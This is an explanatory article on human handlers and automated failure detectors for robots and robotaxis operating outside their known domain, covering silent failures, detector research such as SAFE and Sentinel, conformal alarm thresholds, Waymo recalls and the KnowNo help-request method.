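# Human handlers for robots outside their known domain: what human oversight can catch and what it misses

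## What it means for a person to check a robot outside its known domain

A human handler supervises a robot, on site or remotely, and can advise, correct or stop it. Companies that run robotaxis, delivery robots, warehouse arms and humanoid robots rely on handlers because the robots' software works well in conditions close to those it was trained and tested in, but unpredictably in others. An intervention is any act by which the handler changes what the robot does. How much protection a handler provides depends largely on how the software fails, because some failures set off an alarm and others look exactly like normal work.

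### How a learned policy picks an action

A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Engineers used to write policies by hand. Today a policy is usually a neural network, and developers train it largely on recordings of people operating robots, so that it outputs roughly what a person did in a similar situation. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction, such as "put the bag in the tray", and outputs robot movements. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) uses the term only for models that generate the control commands themselves, not for those that only choose from a set of ready-made skills.

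In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the general form of such a policy as π(A | o), where o is the observation and A is a short sequence of future movements. The observation consists of the current camera images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own joints. Most of these models use only the current observation, so a policy that has just failed to grip an object may have no record of the attempt at the next step.

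Nothing in this design obliges the policy to output a hesitant action in a strange situation. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, shows why. At each step it outputs seven numbers, one for each dimension of movement, and picks each number from 256 possible values. The network gives every value k a score z(k) and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all values j

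The probabilities add up to one whatever the camera shows, and none of the 256 values stands for "unfamiliar scene". If one value scores ten points above all the others, it gets a probability of about 99%. The formula has no term for how far the image lies from the training images. Training does not supply the missing information either. As Godwin (2026) points out in *CalVLA*, learning to imitate demonstrated actions does not teach a model whether its behaviour will succeed, and a robot can keep issuing confident actions after a missed grasp.

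*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the usual standard for a robot's confidence, which is that the robot should complete 80% of the attempts on which it reports 80% confidence. Godwin gave OpenVLA an easier test, which required only that its confidence be lower on failed attempts than on successful ones. The robot made 100 simulated attempts at ordinary benchmark tasks, covering ten tasks from ten starting states each, and failed 42 of them. The model's own confidence scored 0.45, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Further training on labelled successes and failures raised the score to 0.74, but a handler who relied on the original confidence would have done no better than chance at telling failures from successes.

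### Known domain, operational design domain, training data

"Outside its domain" can refer to three different boundaries. A robot's known domain is the set of conditions and tasks in which tests or past use have shown that it works. Its operational design domain is the written list of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, places) in which the maker says it may operate. The training distribution is the spread of the data the robot's model learned from, and an input unlike that data is out of distribution.

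The operational design domain began as an idea in car safety, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that its boundaries do not always match those of the data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the mismatch with a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain, so the car is not expected to read it. A rare European sign lies inside, but the model may never learn it if only a handful of training images contain it. The model can even miss a European sign that the data did cover, because developers tuned the training for the best overall score rather than for each sign. In both European cases the car is within its operational design domain, so a check of road type, speed and weather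 would find nothing wrong.

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that was being towed facing backwards, at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car carried riders, and nobody was injured. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because its orientation did not match that of the tow truck. Waymo called the scenario rare, which does not mean that the training data contained nothing like it, so the case fits the definition of out of distribution only loosely. Still, the cars were permitted to drive on that road, and the software failed because of an object on it. Both cars ran the same software, so the same unusual sight could cause the same error twice.

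Conditions can also change around a robot while the written categories that define its domain stay the same. When a road crew closes two lanes of a freeway at night, the road type, speed limit and weather do not change. Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 because its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo announced two more in November, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

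Robots can succeed in unfamiliar settings, but their limits are hard to guess. π0.5, a recent vision-language-action model, can work in kitchens and bedrooms that its training data never included. Kadam and Parsa describe a test suite called LIBERO-PRO, in which researchers moved objects slightly from their training positions. OpenVLA and an earlier model, π0, had both succeeded on more than 90% of the standard tasks, but after the change they succeeded on none. π0.5 did better, but its success rate was only 38% on one set of tasks. The two versions of the table would look nearly the same to a person. A handler therefore cannot rely on whether a scene looks strange, because one that looks ordinary may already lie outside the robot's known domain.

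### The robot asks, or the handler notices

Imagine a robot arm in a warehouse that lifts bags of liquid soap off a conveyor belt and sets them in trays. Its policy was trained on thousands of intact bags. One bag arrives torn along the top seam, half empty and leaking.

When the arm's failure detector works, it detects the sagging shape or the wet surface. The detector is a separate piece of software that scores the running policy and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. The arm stops above the belt and sends a help request, which asks a handler for an answer or correction. A handler in another building sees a camera image with options to try again, skip the bag or move it to the reject bin. She sees the tear, chooses the reject bin and adds an instruction to grip the bag near the bottom, which the arm follows.

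This check can fail at any step. The detector's threshold may be too high, the image may not show the leak, or the handler may mistake the shine for ordinary plastic. Even if she answers correctly, the robot may still spill the soap, because its policy was never trained on torn bags.

Now suppose that the tear runs along the underside. The bag looks normal from above, so the policy outputs its usual movement with its usual confidence, and the detector raises no alarm. The arm lifts the bag across three other orders, drips soap on all of them, and reaches for the next item. This is a silent failure, an error that the robot makes with apparent confidence and without any alarm. The handler receives no help request, so to stop the arm she must spot a wet streak on one of several screens, decide that it matters, and press the stop button.

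Answering a help request and catching a silent failure make different demands on the handler. To answer a request, she needs to quickly understand a scene she hasn't been watching and pick an option the robot can carry out. She already knows from the alarm where to look and that something may be wrong, and the arm is paused until she responds. To catch a silent failure, she needs to keep watching when nothing has happened for an hour, know in detail what normal work looks like, and be willing to interrupt a machine that is nearly always right. Psychologists call the tendency to check less under these conditions automation complacency. There is no reason to assume that a person who is good at answering requests is also good at noticing failures. A company's records can easily hide the difference, because a log of help requests contains none of the silent failures, however well handlers answered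 the requests.

A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let d be the share of the robot's errors that trigger a help request, a the share of those requests that end well, and n the share of silent failures that the handler notices in time. The share of errors that the whole arrangement catches is then

d × a + (1 − d) × n

In an invented example, the robot asks for help with 80% of its errors (d = 0.8), handlers answer 95% of those requests correctly (a = 0.95), and they notice 30% of the silent failures (n = 0.3). Together, the robot and its handlers catch 82% of errors. Answering every request correctly would raise that to 86%, while noticing 60% of silent failures instead of 30% would raise it to 88%. The better handlers already are at answering requests, the more of the remaining risk comes from errors the robot never asks about.

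### Forms of human control

Handlers have very different amounts of control, and a quick way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the handler does nothing.

When a handler must approve each action, the robot proposes one and waits, so it does not move if the handler is absent. Each action has to be fairly large, such as picking up one bag, because robots need new motor commands tens of times a second and nobody can approve those one by one. When the handler supervises with a right of veto, the robot goes ahead unless the handler objects, so a handler who has looked away has the same effect as one who is content with the action.

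Remote assistance is advice sent to a robot or vehicle that keeps controlling its own movement. A remote assistant might confirm to a robotaxi that it may pass a parked lorry on the left, while the car's software still steers and brakes. Without the advice, the car typically waits or looks for another way. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, a person directly controls the movement from a distance, so the vehicle has no driver if that person does not act or the connection is lost. California's 2026 rules for driverless vehicles set licensing and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A takeover is the transfer of control from the machine to a person. If nobody takes over, the remaining protection is the fallback stop, a state such as parked or motionless that the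 robot enters by itself when it cannot continue safely.

These arrangements are much older than learned policies. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the term supervisory control for work in which a person instructs a computer from time to time and keeps receiving information from it, while the computer handles the moment-to-moment sensing and acting. In one system from his laboratory, an operator recorded a short routine for unscrewing a nut. A robot arm then ran the routine on its own, using a force reading to detect whether the nut had come free.

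Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and introduced a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still use. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. If the handler doesn't respond, the action is therefore blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. At level 10 the computer decides what to do and whether to tell the person.

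A single level of automation describes the warehouse arm rather badly. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, assigned a separate level to each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. When the arm asks for help, a person chooses the action and the machine still does most of the rest. During a silent failure, the machine performs all four functions, and the handler has to redo the analysis without any sign that it went wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it. In the warehouse, someone who used to lift bags now watches screens, and skill at the old job does not guarantee skill at the new one.

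Carmakers use another scale, from the engineering society SAE International, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation with no limits on where the car may go). In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that count only systems at levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems. Systems at these levels perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The scale describes how much of the driving the system does and under what conditions, but it does not specify what a remote handler may do, or how fast.

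### Why movement is harder to check than text

A person who uses a chatbot can read a draft and delete it before sending, but a robot's error can become motion before anyone has had a chance to examine it, according to Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI*. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, an industry engineer describes how a chess-playing robot broke a child's finger in 2022 because the child had not moved his hand away before the robot made its move. A supervisor with a stop button would have had perhaps a second to prevent the injury.

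The harm may also be permanent, which Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson regard as the most dangerous property of AI systems that act physically. They add that software remedies, such as restoring an earlier version or shutting a system down, become much harder once the machines are in many warehouses, hospitals and homes. Software agents can do lasting damage too, for example by transferring money, but people can often test software first on an exact copy of the system, while a simulated warehouse only approximates the friction and spilled soap of a real one.

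Stopping a robot can itself be dangerous. A parked delivery robot is usually harmless, but a drone that cuts its motors falls, and a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going. The warehouse arm can safely freeze while holding an intact bag, but a torn bag will keep dripping onto the orders below. Stanford Law School lists slowing down, stopping, requesting human help and switching to a simpler controller as possible safe responses. Choosing among them requires a correct view of the situation, and a handler who sees only the robot's own camera image may miss the same things the robot does. If a pallet blocks that camera, neither the software nor the handler can see the worker standing behind it.

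## How a robot can tell that it has left its known domain

The warehouse arm stops above a torn bag only if its failure detector raises an alarm. Every few moments, most detectors compute a single number from evidence such as the camera image or the policy's planned movements, and they raise an alarm when that number passes a threshold. The designs differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some measure how unusual the situation is, and others measure how closely the run resembles earlier failures.

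### Unfamiliar scenes and disagreeing copies

The simplest approach is to measure how far the current input is from familiar ones. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. The detector compares the current image's embedding with embeddings from successful runs and treats a large distance as a warning. It would probably flag a bag torn along the top, but it would miss one torn along the underside, because that image is nearly the same as an image of an intact bag.

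Random network distillation can detect unfamiliar images without storing familiar ones. Engineers take a network with random weights and train a second network to predict its outputs on familiar images. The second network's predictions are accurate on images like those it trained on and poor on others, so its error can serve as a novelty score.

Engineers can also train several copies of a policy on the same data, each from a different random starting point. The copies learn nearly the same response to situations that are common in the data but may respond differently to rare ones, so disagreement among them can indicate that the robot has left its known domain. Five copies might all close the gripper at the same point on an intact bag, but several centimetres apart on a torn one. Using five copies takes about five times as much computing as using one, and the method fails if all five have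 learned the same mistake.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on a simulated arm. The researchers trained five small networks to predict how the arm would move after each command. They scored each step by the gap between the predicted and actual movement, relative to the expected error, which was larger when the networks' predictions differed more. Over 640 attempts, these scores were only about 0.01 better at ranking failures above successes than a baseline that used the task, the elapsed time and the arm's motion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had set 0.02 in advance as the smallest gain of practical use. The five networks also did not clearly outperform a single linear model trained on the same data.

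A detector can measure novelty accurately and still predict failure poorly. In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) tested detectors on two simulated robots that close a box together. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes and shapes, the robots' policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three embedding-based detectors flagged every one of those successful runs, and each flag would have interrupted a handler needlessly.

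### Warning signs inside the policy

A policy's network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, between the camera image and the motor command. *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) reports that in vision-language-action models, these activations differ between runs heading for success and runs heading for failure, and that the difference looks similar across tasks.

To build such a detector, engineers run the policy many times, record its activations and label each run a success or a failure. They then train a small network f to turn the activations h(t) at step t into a score r(t) = f(h(t)), leaving the policy unchanged. The policy computes its activations before the arm moves, so the alarm can in principle come before the mistake. Gu and colleagues tested the detector on OpenVLA, π0 and a variant called π0-FAST, in simulation and on physical robots, and included tasks that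 the detector had not been trained on.

This fits Godwin's result with OpenVLA, whose confidence became informative only after further training on labelled outcomes. The network seems to contain the useful information, but extracting it requires recorded failures.

The labels on those failures are crude. If the arm works properly for 20 seconds and then drops a bag, all 20 seconds are labelled as failure in SAFE's training data. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran three policies 500 times each in simulation, with 50 attempts at each of ten long tasks, and marked by hand the moment a run first went wrong. They first trained their detector on rough automatic signs of trouble: successive plans that conflict, movements close to zero, and unusually large movements. They then trained it on hand-marked labels for a small share of the runs, chosen because the detector was least certain about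 them.

Ma and colleagues tested the new detector on seven tasks it had not trained on. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The new detector scored 0.91 with π0, compared with 0.77 for SAFE, and 0.86 with π0-FAST, compared with 0.82. It did not improve on SAFE with OpenVLA. Its two versions scored 0.50 and 0.56 at telling whole failed OpenVLA runs from successful ones, which is close to guessing. They suggest that this is because OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare.

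The automatic signs were misleading when used alone. With π0, the two versions of a detector trained only on these signs scored 0.31 and 0.42, worse than chance. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same futile grasp. Its plans then agree with one another, so a detector that treats inconsistency as a sign of trouble rates them as normal.

### Plans that conflict and tasks that stall

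Sentinel, a detector in Agia's dissertation, checks whether a robot's successive plans are consistent and whether the robot is making progress. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 movements and carries out eight, the last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. The consistency check compares these two sets of movements, which should roughly agree in normal operation.

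Comparing one old plan with one new plan would cause false alarms, because there may be several good options. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the policy may happen to output one route and then the other. Sentinel therefore draws many plans from the policy at each planning step and compares the two whole sets. If D(i) is the statistical distance between the i-th set and the next one, over the moments that both cover, the score after j comparisons is

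η = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(j)

Adding up the distances makes it possible to detect a slight jitter that would look harmless at any single step.

However, an arm can move consistently throughout a run and still put the soap in the wrong tray. For such cases Sentinel uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text. The model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and classifies the robot as on course or not. The video is necessary because GPT-4o, when given only a single image, labelled every box-closing run a failure. Each answer took 14 seconds on average, which is fast enough to catch a stalled robot but far too slow to prevent a collision.

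In simulated tests where the robots mostly failed in this consistent way, the consistency check detected 44% of failures and the combination detected 93%, with a false alarm rate about seven percentage points higher. Agia also tested Sentinel on a physical robot that pushes a chair into place, in ten successful and ten failed runs. The consistency check detected eight of the failures with one false alarm, the vision-language model detected nine with none, and together they detected all ten with one. These results are encouraging, but a single run changes each of these rates by ten percentage points.

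### Predicting what an action will lead to

A gripper that is about to knock a bottle off a shelf may look fine until it touches the bottle. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the expected result of an action as well as the present scene.

One method trains two networks. The first compresses a camera image into a description of the scene and turns that description into a risk score. In training, every image from a successful run has a target score of 0. In a failed run of T steps, the target at step t is t / (T − 1), so it rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and nobody has to mark when the failure began. The second network takes the current description and the policy's proposed movements, and predicts the description of the scene after those movements. The first network then scores this predicted scene. The system raises an alarm if the score for either the current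 or the predicted scene passes its threshold.

The prediction depends on the proposed action. When the team replaced the proposed movements with movements from another run of the same task, balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that do not. A coin toss scores 0.5.

On a physical robot running π0.5, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. SAFE scored 0.69, 0.89 and 0.68 on the same tasks, and the policy succeeded in 60%, 75% and 50% of attempts. Prediction added 14 milliseconds to the policy's 67, so the robot could run it before each planned sequence. Sentinel's consistency check, which has to generate many plans, brought the total to 224 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms but did not let them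 stop the robot, so the experiment does not show how many failures a stop would have prevented.

### Where the alarm threshold comes from

All of these scores need a threshold, and most recent work sets it with conformal prediction. The method calculates the threshold from a set of calibration runs and a false-alarm rate the engineers are willing to accept.

Suppose the warehouse has recorded 50 successful runs of the arm, and the engineers accept a false alarm in 10% of successful runs. They note the highest score that the detector gave in each run and sort the 50 values from smallest to largest. With n calibration runs and a permitted false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the value in position

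(n + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

Here 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46, so the threshold is the 46th smallest score. If that score is 0.62, the arm stops whenever a later score exceeds 0.62.

If conditions have not changed, nothing distinguishes the next successful run from the 50 before it, so its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The run sets off a false alarm only if that score lands in places 47 to 51, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. If the engineers had used the 45th score, six places would have led to an alarm and the probability would have been 11.8%, which is over the limit. This holds regardless of how the detector works or how its scores are distributed.

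The rule needs enough calibration runs. With ten runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the formula gives 11 × 0.95, which rounds up to 11, so the threshold would be the eleventh-lowest of only ten scores. Ten runs can support a bound of 1 in 11 at best, or about 9%. Agia had ten calibration runs for the chair-pushing robot and set the threshold at the 95% level, so the rule above would not support a 5% bound there. The bound also applies to the average false-alarm rate over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With one set of 50 runs, the true rate could easily be 6% or 14%.

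SAFE and several later detectors use a threshold that changes during the run. At each moment, the threshold is a fixed margin above the average score of successful runs at that moment. This allows for difficult stages, such as reaching into a crowded bin, when scores rise even in successful runs.

Conformal prediction does not guarantee that the detector catches failures. The calibration used only successful runs, so it gives no information about how failed runs score. A detector that output random numbers would also meet the 10% bound on false alarms, and it would catch about 10% of failures. Agia acknowledges that Sentinel does not guarantee detection and notes that such a guarantee would require failed runs as well. Even then, it would cover only failures like those collected.

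A failure is silent if its score stays below the threshold, whatever the reason. Engineers can lower the threshold to catch more of these failures, but then the handler receives more needless alarms.

### Calibration outside the known domain

The argument about ranks depends on the next run resembling the calibration runs. Runs outside the known domain do not resemble them, so the bound on false alarms no longer holds where the handler most needs a reliable alarm.

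A detector's false-alarm rate can rise sharply in new conditions. On the box-closing task, Agia set the embedding detectors' thresholds to allow false alarms in about 5% of successful runs. The detectors flagged between 2% and 5% of successful runs with familiar boxes, but every successful run with unfamiliar ones. Handlers will soon complain about false alarms this frequent, which makes the problem obvious. They won't complain when failing runs in new conditions get ordinary scores, because the detector raises no alarm.

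In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to widen the calibration before the robot meets new conditions. They start from SAFE and alter the robot's ordinary tasks. On a physical Franka arm, one task was to pick up a cube and place it in a bowl. The team added a plush toy or a marker pen to the scene, changed the background, or reworded the instruction. They ran the policy under each altered condition, recorded whether it succeeded, and added these runs to the detector's training and calibration data. For π0, they trained the detector on 44 ordinary and 32 altered runs and calibrated it on 42 ordinary and 30 altered ones.

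The test conditions were even harder, with new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. The team reports an F1 score, which combines the share of failures the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Averaged over nine alarm settings, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST.

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in new conditions, but a handler who waited for its alarms with the π0 policy would have had little protection. At the setting meant to allow 10% false alarms, F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.30, which means that SAFECAST still missed most failures. More than half of the test runs failed, so a device that raised the alarm on every run would have had an F1 of 0.73.

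The method also does not restore the guarantee. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that performance may still degrade when the robot meets changes unlike those they rehearsed. Rehearsing more kinds of change did not solve this. In simulation, pooling many more kinds of alteration generally gave worse results than using only added objects and reworded instructions. The engineers have to guess which changes the robot will meet, so they can miss the unforeseen ones that take it outside its known domain.

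### From simulation to a physical robot

Detectors that do almost perfectly in simulation can do much worse on hardware. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a detector that also reads activations but first breaks them into parts a person can interpret. A network called a sparse autoencoder rewrites each set of activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. Each nonzero number tends to track one thing, such as the gripper being near the bowl or being about to close. The team names these features by a fixed rule and keeps a name only if it also fits recordings that weren't used to choose it.

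An alarm from this detector can include a reason. For example, if the feature for closing the gripper is active while the feature for being near the bowl is not, the handler learns that the arm is closing its gripper too early. If the reason is correct, it would help a handler who has only a few seconds to understand an unfamiliar scene. In one task on a physical robot, the written explanation identified the correct failure in three of the eight cases that the team could score.

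The detector did much worse on a physical robot than in simulation. In simulation with π0.5, it had an AUROC of 0.991 over 77 failed and 88 successful attempts. It caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms on 3% of the successes. The physical robot was a Franka arm with a six-joint hand. When it had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, AUROC was 0.70 over 19 attempts, 11 of which failed. When it had to stack cups, AUROC was 0.60 over 22 attempts, 14 of which failed. With so few attempts, either result could be due to chance.

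Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to the recordings. A person stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the images in a failed attempt showed the failure. In the simulations with OpenVLA, failing attempts ran to the time limit, and the share was 64% to 66%. When the team trained the detector on equally few simulated attempts, its median AUROC was between 0.86 and 1.00, so the small number of attempts is probably not the main cause of the drop. The early stops are a plausible cause, and ending the simulated recordings two seconds after each failure begins would test this directly.

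If the explanation is right, an attentive handler makes such a detector harder to train, because stopping the robot early leaves the detector little to learn from. The best of several variants still caught eight of the 11 stove failures, typically two seconds before the person stopped the arm, with one false alarm. On the cups, the best variant detected all six failures that involved the second cup but missed all four that involved the first. Those four attempts had ended before the robot reached any stage in which the detector had learned to recognise trouble.

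### Early warning or elapsed time

Many of the published results are open to a more basic doubt. In most tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing run continues until a time limit, so long runs are mostly failures. A timer set slightly longer than a normal run would therefore look like an excellent failure detector, even though it would detect nothing until the robot was already overdue.

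Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the detector's score with a count of elapsed steps, which uses no camera or other sensor, and applying the same calibration and alarm rules as for the published detectors. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the step count had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for FIPER, a detector that combines image novelty with uncertainty about actions. On the recordings of Sentinel's chair-pushing robot, the step count scored 0.90 and versions of the consistency check scored between 0.75 and 0.85. Only the vision-language model scored higher, at 0.95, and with 20 runs that lead could be due to chance.

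They also worked out the best balanced accuracy that any clock could reach on a given set of runs:

½ × (1 + D)

At any moment, some share of the successful runs and some share of the failed runs have ended. D is the largest amount by which the first share exceeds the second. If every success ends before any failure does, D is 1 and a clock can be perfect. In 21 of 25 sets of recordings released with FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE, the best possible clock reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.76. To confirm the cause, the team ran 816 new simulated attempts and changed only the rule for ending a run. The clock's balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.97.

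A fairer test includes only runs that are still going at a given moment, since they have all lasted the same amount of time. A quarter of the way to the time limit, the detectors did little better than chance, which is a balanced accuracy of 0.5. FIPER scored between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough runs to judge, and Sentinel's consistency check scored between 0.49 and 0.63 on the block-pushing task.

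Some evidence favors the detectors over the clock. On a measure that gives less credit for late alarms, the clock never clearly beat FIPER. Ahmed and colleagues compared their sparse-feature detector in simulation with a rule that raises an alarm when a run outlasts 95% of the successful ones. The detector raised its alarm 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, and the rule 49 to 158 steps after. Ma and colleagues report that at its best setting their detector raised alarms before the average hand-marked start of failure. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because an average can mix alarms that come far too early with others that come late. The audit did not include ReAP, which would be a good candidate for the same test because its training target rises with elapsed time by design.

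Li and colleagues also ran 1,248 simulated attempts of equal length at two tasks. Adding camera images to data on the arm's state and actions improved AUROC by 0.0035, again short of their target of 0.02. They conclude that nobody has yet established useful early warning of robot failures. That seems right for the detectors they examined, though they did not rerun SAFE's trained detectors. A late alarm can still alert a handler that an arm has stalled, but it will not keep the soap off the other orders.

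### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Robotaxis have far more engineering behind them than a laboratory arm, but they too can leave their known domain without stopping. Waymo's driverless cars entered freeway construction closures in May 2026, and in June the company issued a recall over ramp-closure signs. In November, several cars again entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

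It is unclear whether any of the cars asked a remote assistant for help before they drove in. If none did, these were silent failures, and better answers from handlers could not have prevented them. If a car did ask and an assistant approved the route, the detector worked but the assistant missed the danger. Waymo responded with software recalls, which suggests that it found at least part of the fault in the software, but an assistant may also have made a mistake.

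A closed lane would be hard for any of the detectors in this section to catch. Traffic cones and patrol cars are familiar objects, so a novelty score might stay low. A car that drives smoothly through a gap in the cones has consistent plans and is making progress towards its destination. A prediction of the next few seconds might show only empty road. The manoeuvre is a failure because the lane is closed, and a detector trained to expect collisions or stalled journeys has not learned to give that a high score.

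## When a robot should stop and ask

An alarm means that a robot may be about to fail. Whether the robot should then call a handler is a separate question, because a call takes the handler's time and leaves the robot standing still. Asking is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost:

(p₁ − p₂) × L > c

Here p₁ is the chance of failure if the robot goes ahead alone, p₂ is the chance of failure with the handler's help, L is the loss from a failure, and c is the cost of asking.

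### Working out the price of a question

Suppose a bag of soap dropped by the warehouse arm ruins $30 worth of orders, and a help request costs $2. Suppose also that with a bag torn along the top, the arm fails 60% of the time alone and 10% of the time when a handler suggests a grip. Asking then prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × $30 = $15, so the arm should ask. If the failure rates with an intact bag are 3% and 1%, asking would prevent an expected loss of only 60 cents, so the arm should carry on.

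Now suppose a bag has split from end to end. The arm drops such bags 95% of the time, and 90% of the time with a handler's advice, because hardly any grip will hold them. Asking prevents an expected loss of $1.50, which is less than the $2 that asking costs. The arm should therefore not ask, even though it is almost certain to fail, because the advice would help so little. The rule only compares asking with going ahead, so it doesn't show that the arm should lift the bag. Letting the bag travel to the end of the belt may be cheaper than either.

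c includes the cost of delay. If each request takes 50 cents' worth of a handler's attention and a stopped belt costs $3 a minute, a 30-second wait brings c to $2 and a five-minute wait brings it to $15.50. After five minutes, even the question about the torn bag has cost more than it was worth. Soap that drips onto the orders below during the wait also adds to c.

Handlers also make mistakes, and p₂ has to include them. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, work through the case of a simulated robot that has just failed and must choose a repair. A wrong repair costs as much as ten retries and a question as much as three. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After a useless reply the robot falls back on its own diagnosis, so p₂ = 0.15 × p₁ + 0.05, and the rule becomes

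(0.85 × p₁ − 0.05) × 10 > 3

The robot should therefore ask if its own diagnosis is wrong more than about 41% of the time. This threshold would fall to 18% if a question counted as much as one retry, and rise to 76% if it counted as much as six. If a question counted as much as ten retries, the robot should never ask, even if its own diagnosis is certain to be wrong.

A company can estimate L and c from its accounts. The two probabilities are harder to estimate because the robot has to do it on the spot and they can change during a job. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* that recent errors helped predict later ones in records of AI coding agents. If robots behave similarly, an arm that has just fumbled one bag should ask more readily about the next.

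### KnowNo and the set of plausible actions

A now common way for a robot to decide when to ask comes from KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). It is for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language and plan with a language model. Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

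The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and its probabilities for the five letters serve as scores. Scoring the written steps directly works badly because the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length. Say the plastic bowl gets 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and the other options very little. Conformal prediction supplies a threshold, perhaps 0.2, and the robot keeps every option that reaches it. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Here both bowls remain, so the robot asks which one the person meant.

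To set the threshold, engineers collect example tasks (400 in these experiments) and mark the right option in each. They then choose a threshold that the right option reaches in the desired share of examples, such as 85%. This calibration limits mistakes, whereas calibrating a failure detector limits false alarms.

The robot is guaranteed to complete at least 85% of new tasks. When the right option is in the set, the robot carries it out if it is the only one, and otherwise the handler picks it. The robot fails only when the right option falls below the threshold, and the calibration limits how often that happens. Ren and colleagues also make the threshold slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular examples the engineers collected. For a task with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest score that the right option receives at any step, so that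 the 85% guarantee covers the whole task.

In one experiment, a robot arm used KnowNo to sort toy food by a person's preferences, but its language model was given only some of them. The target success rate was 75%. The arm completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it always took the highest-scoring option without asking. With KnowNo, it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. With a simpler method, which adds options in order of confidence until their probabilities reach a chosen total, it had to ask at 72% of steps to plan equally well. A mobile robot in an office kitchen asked for help in 67% of tasks with KnowNo and 81% with the simpler method.

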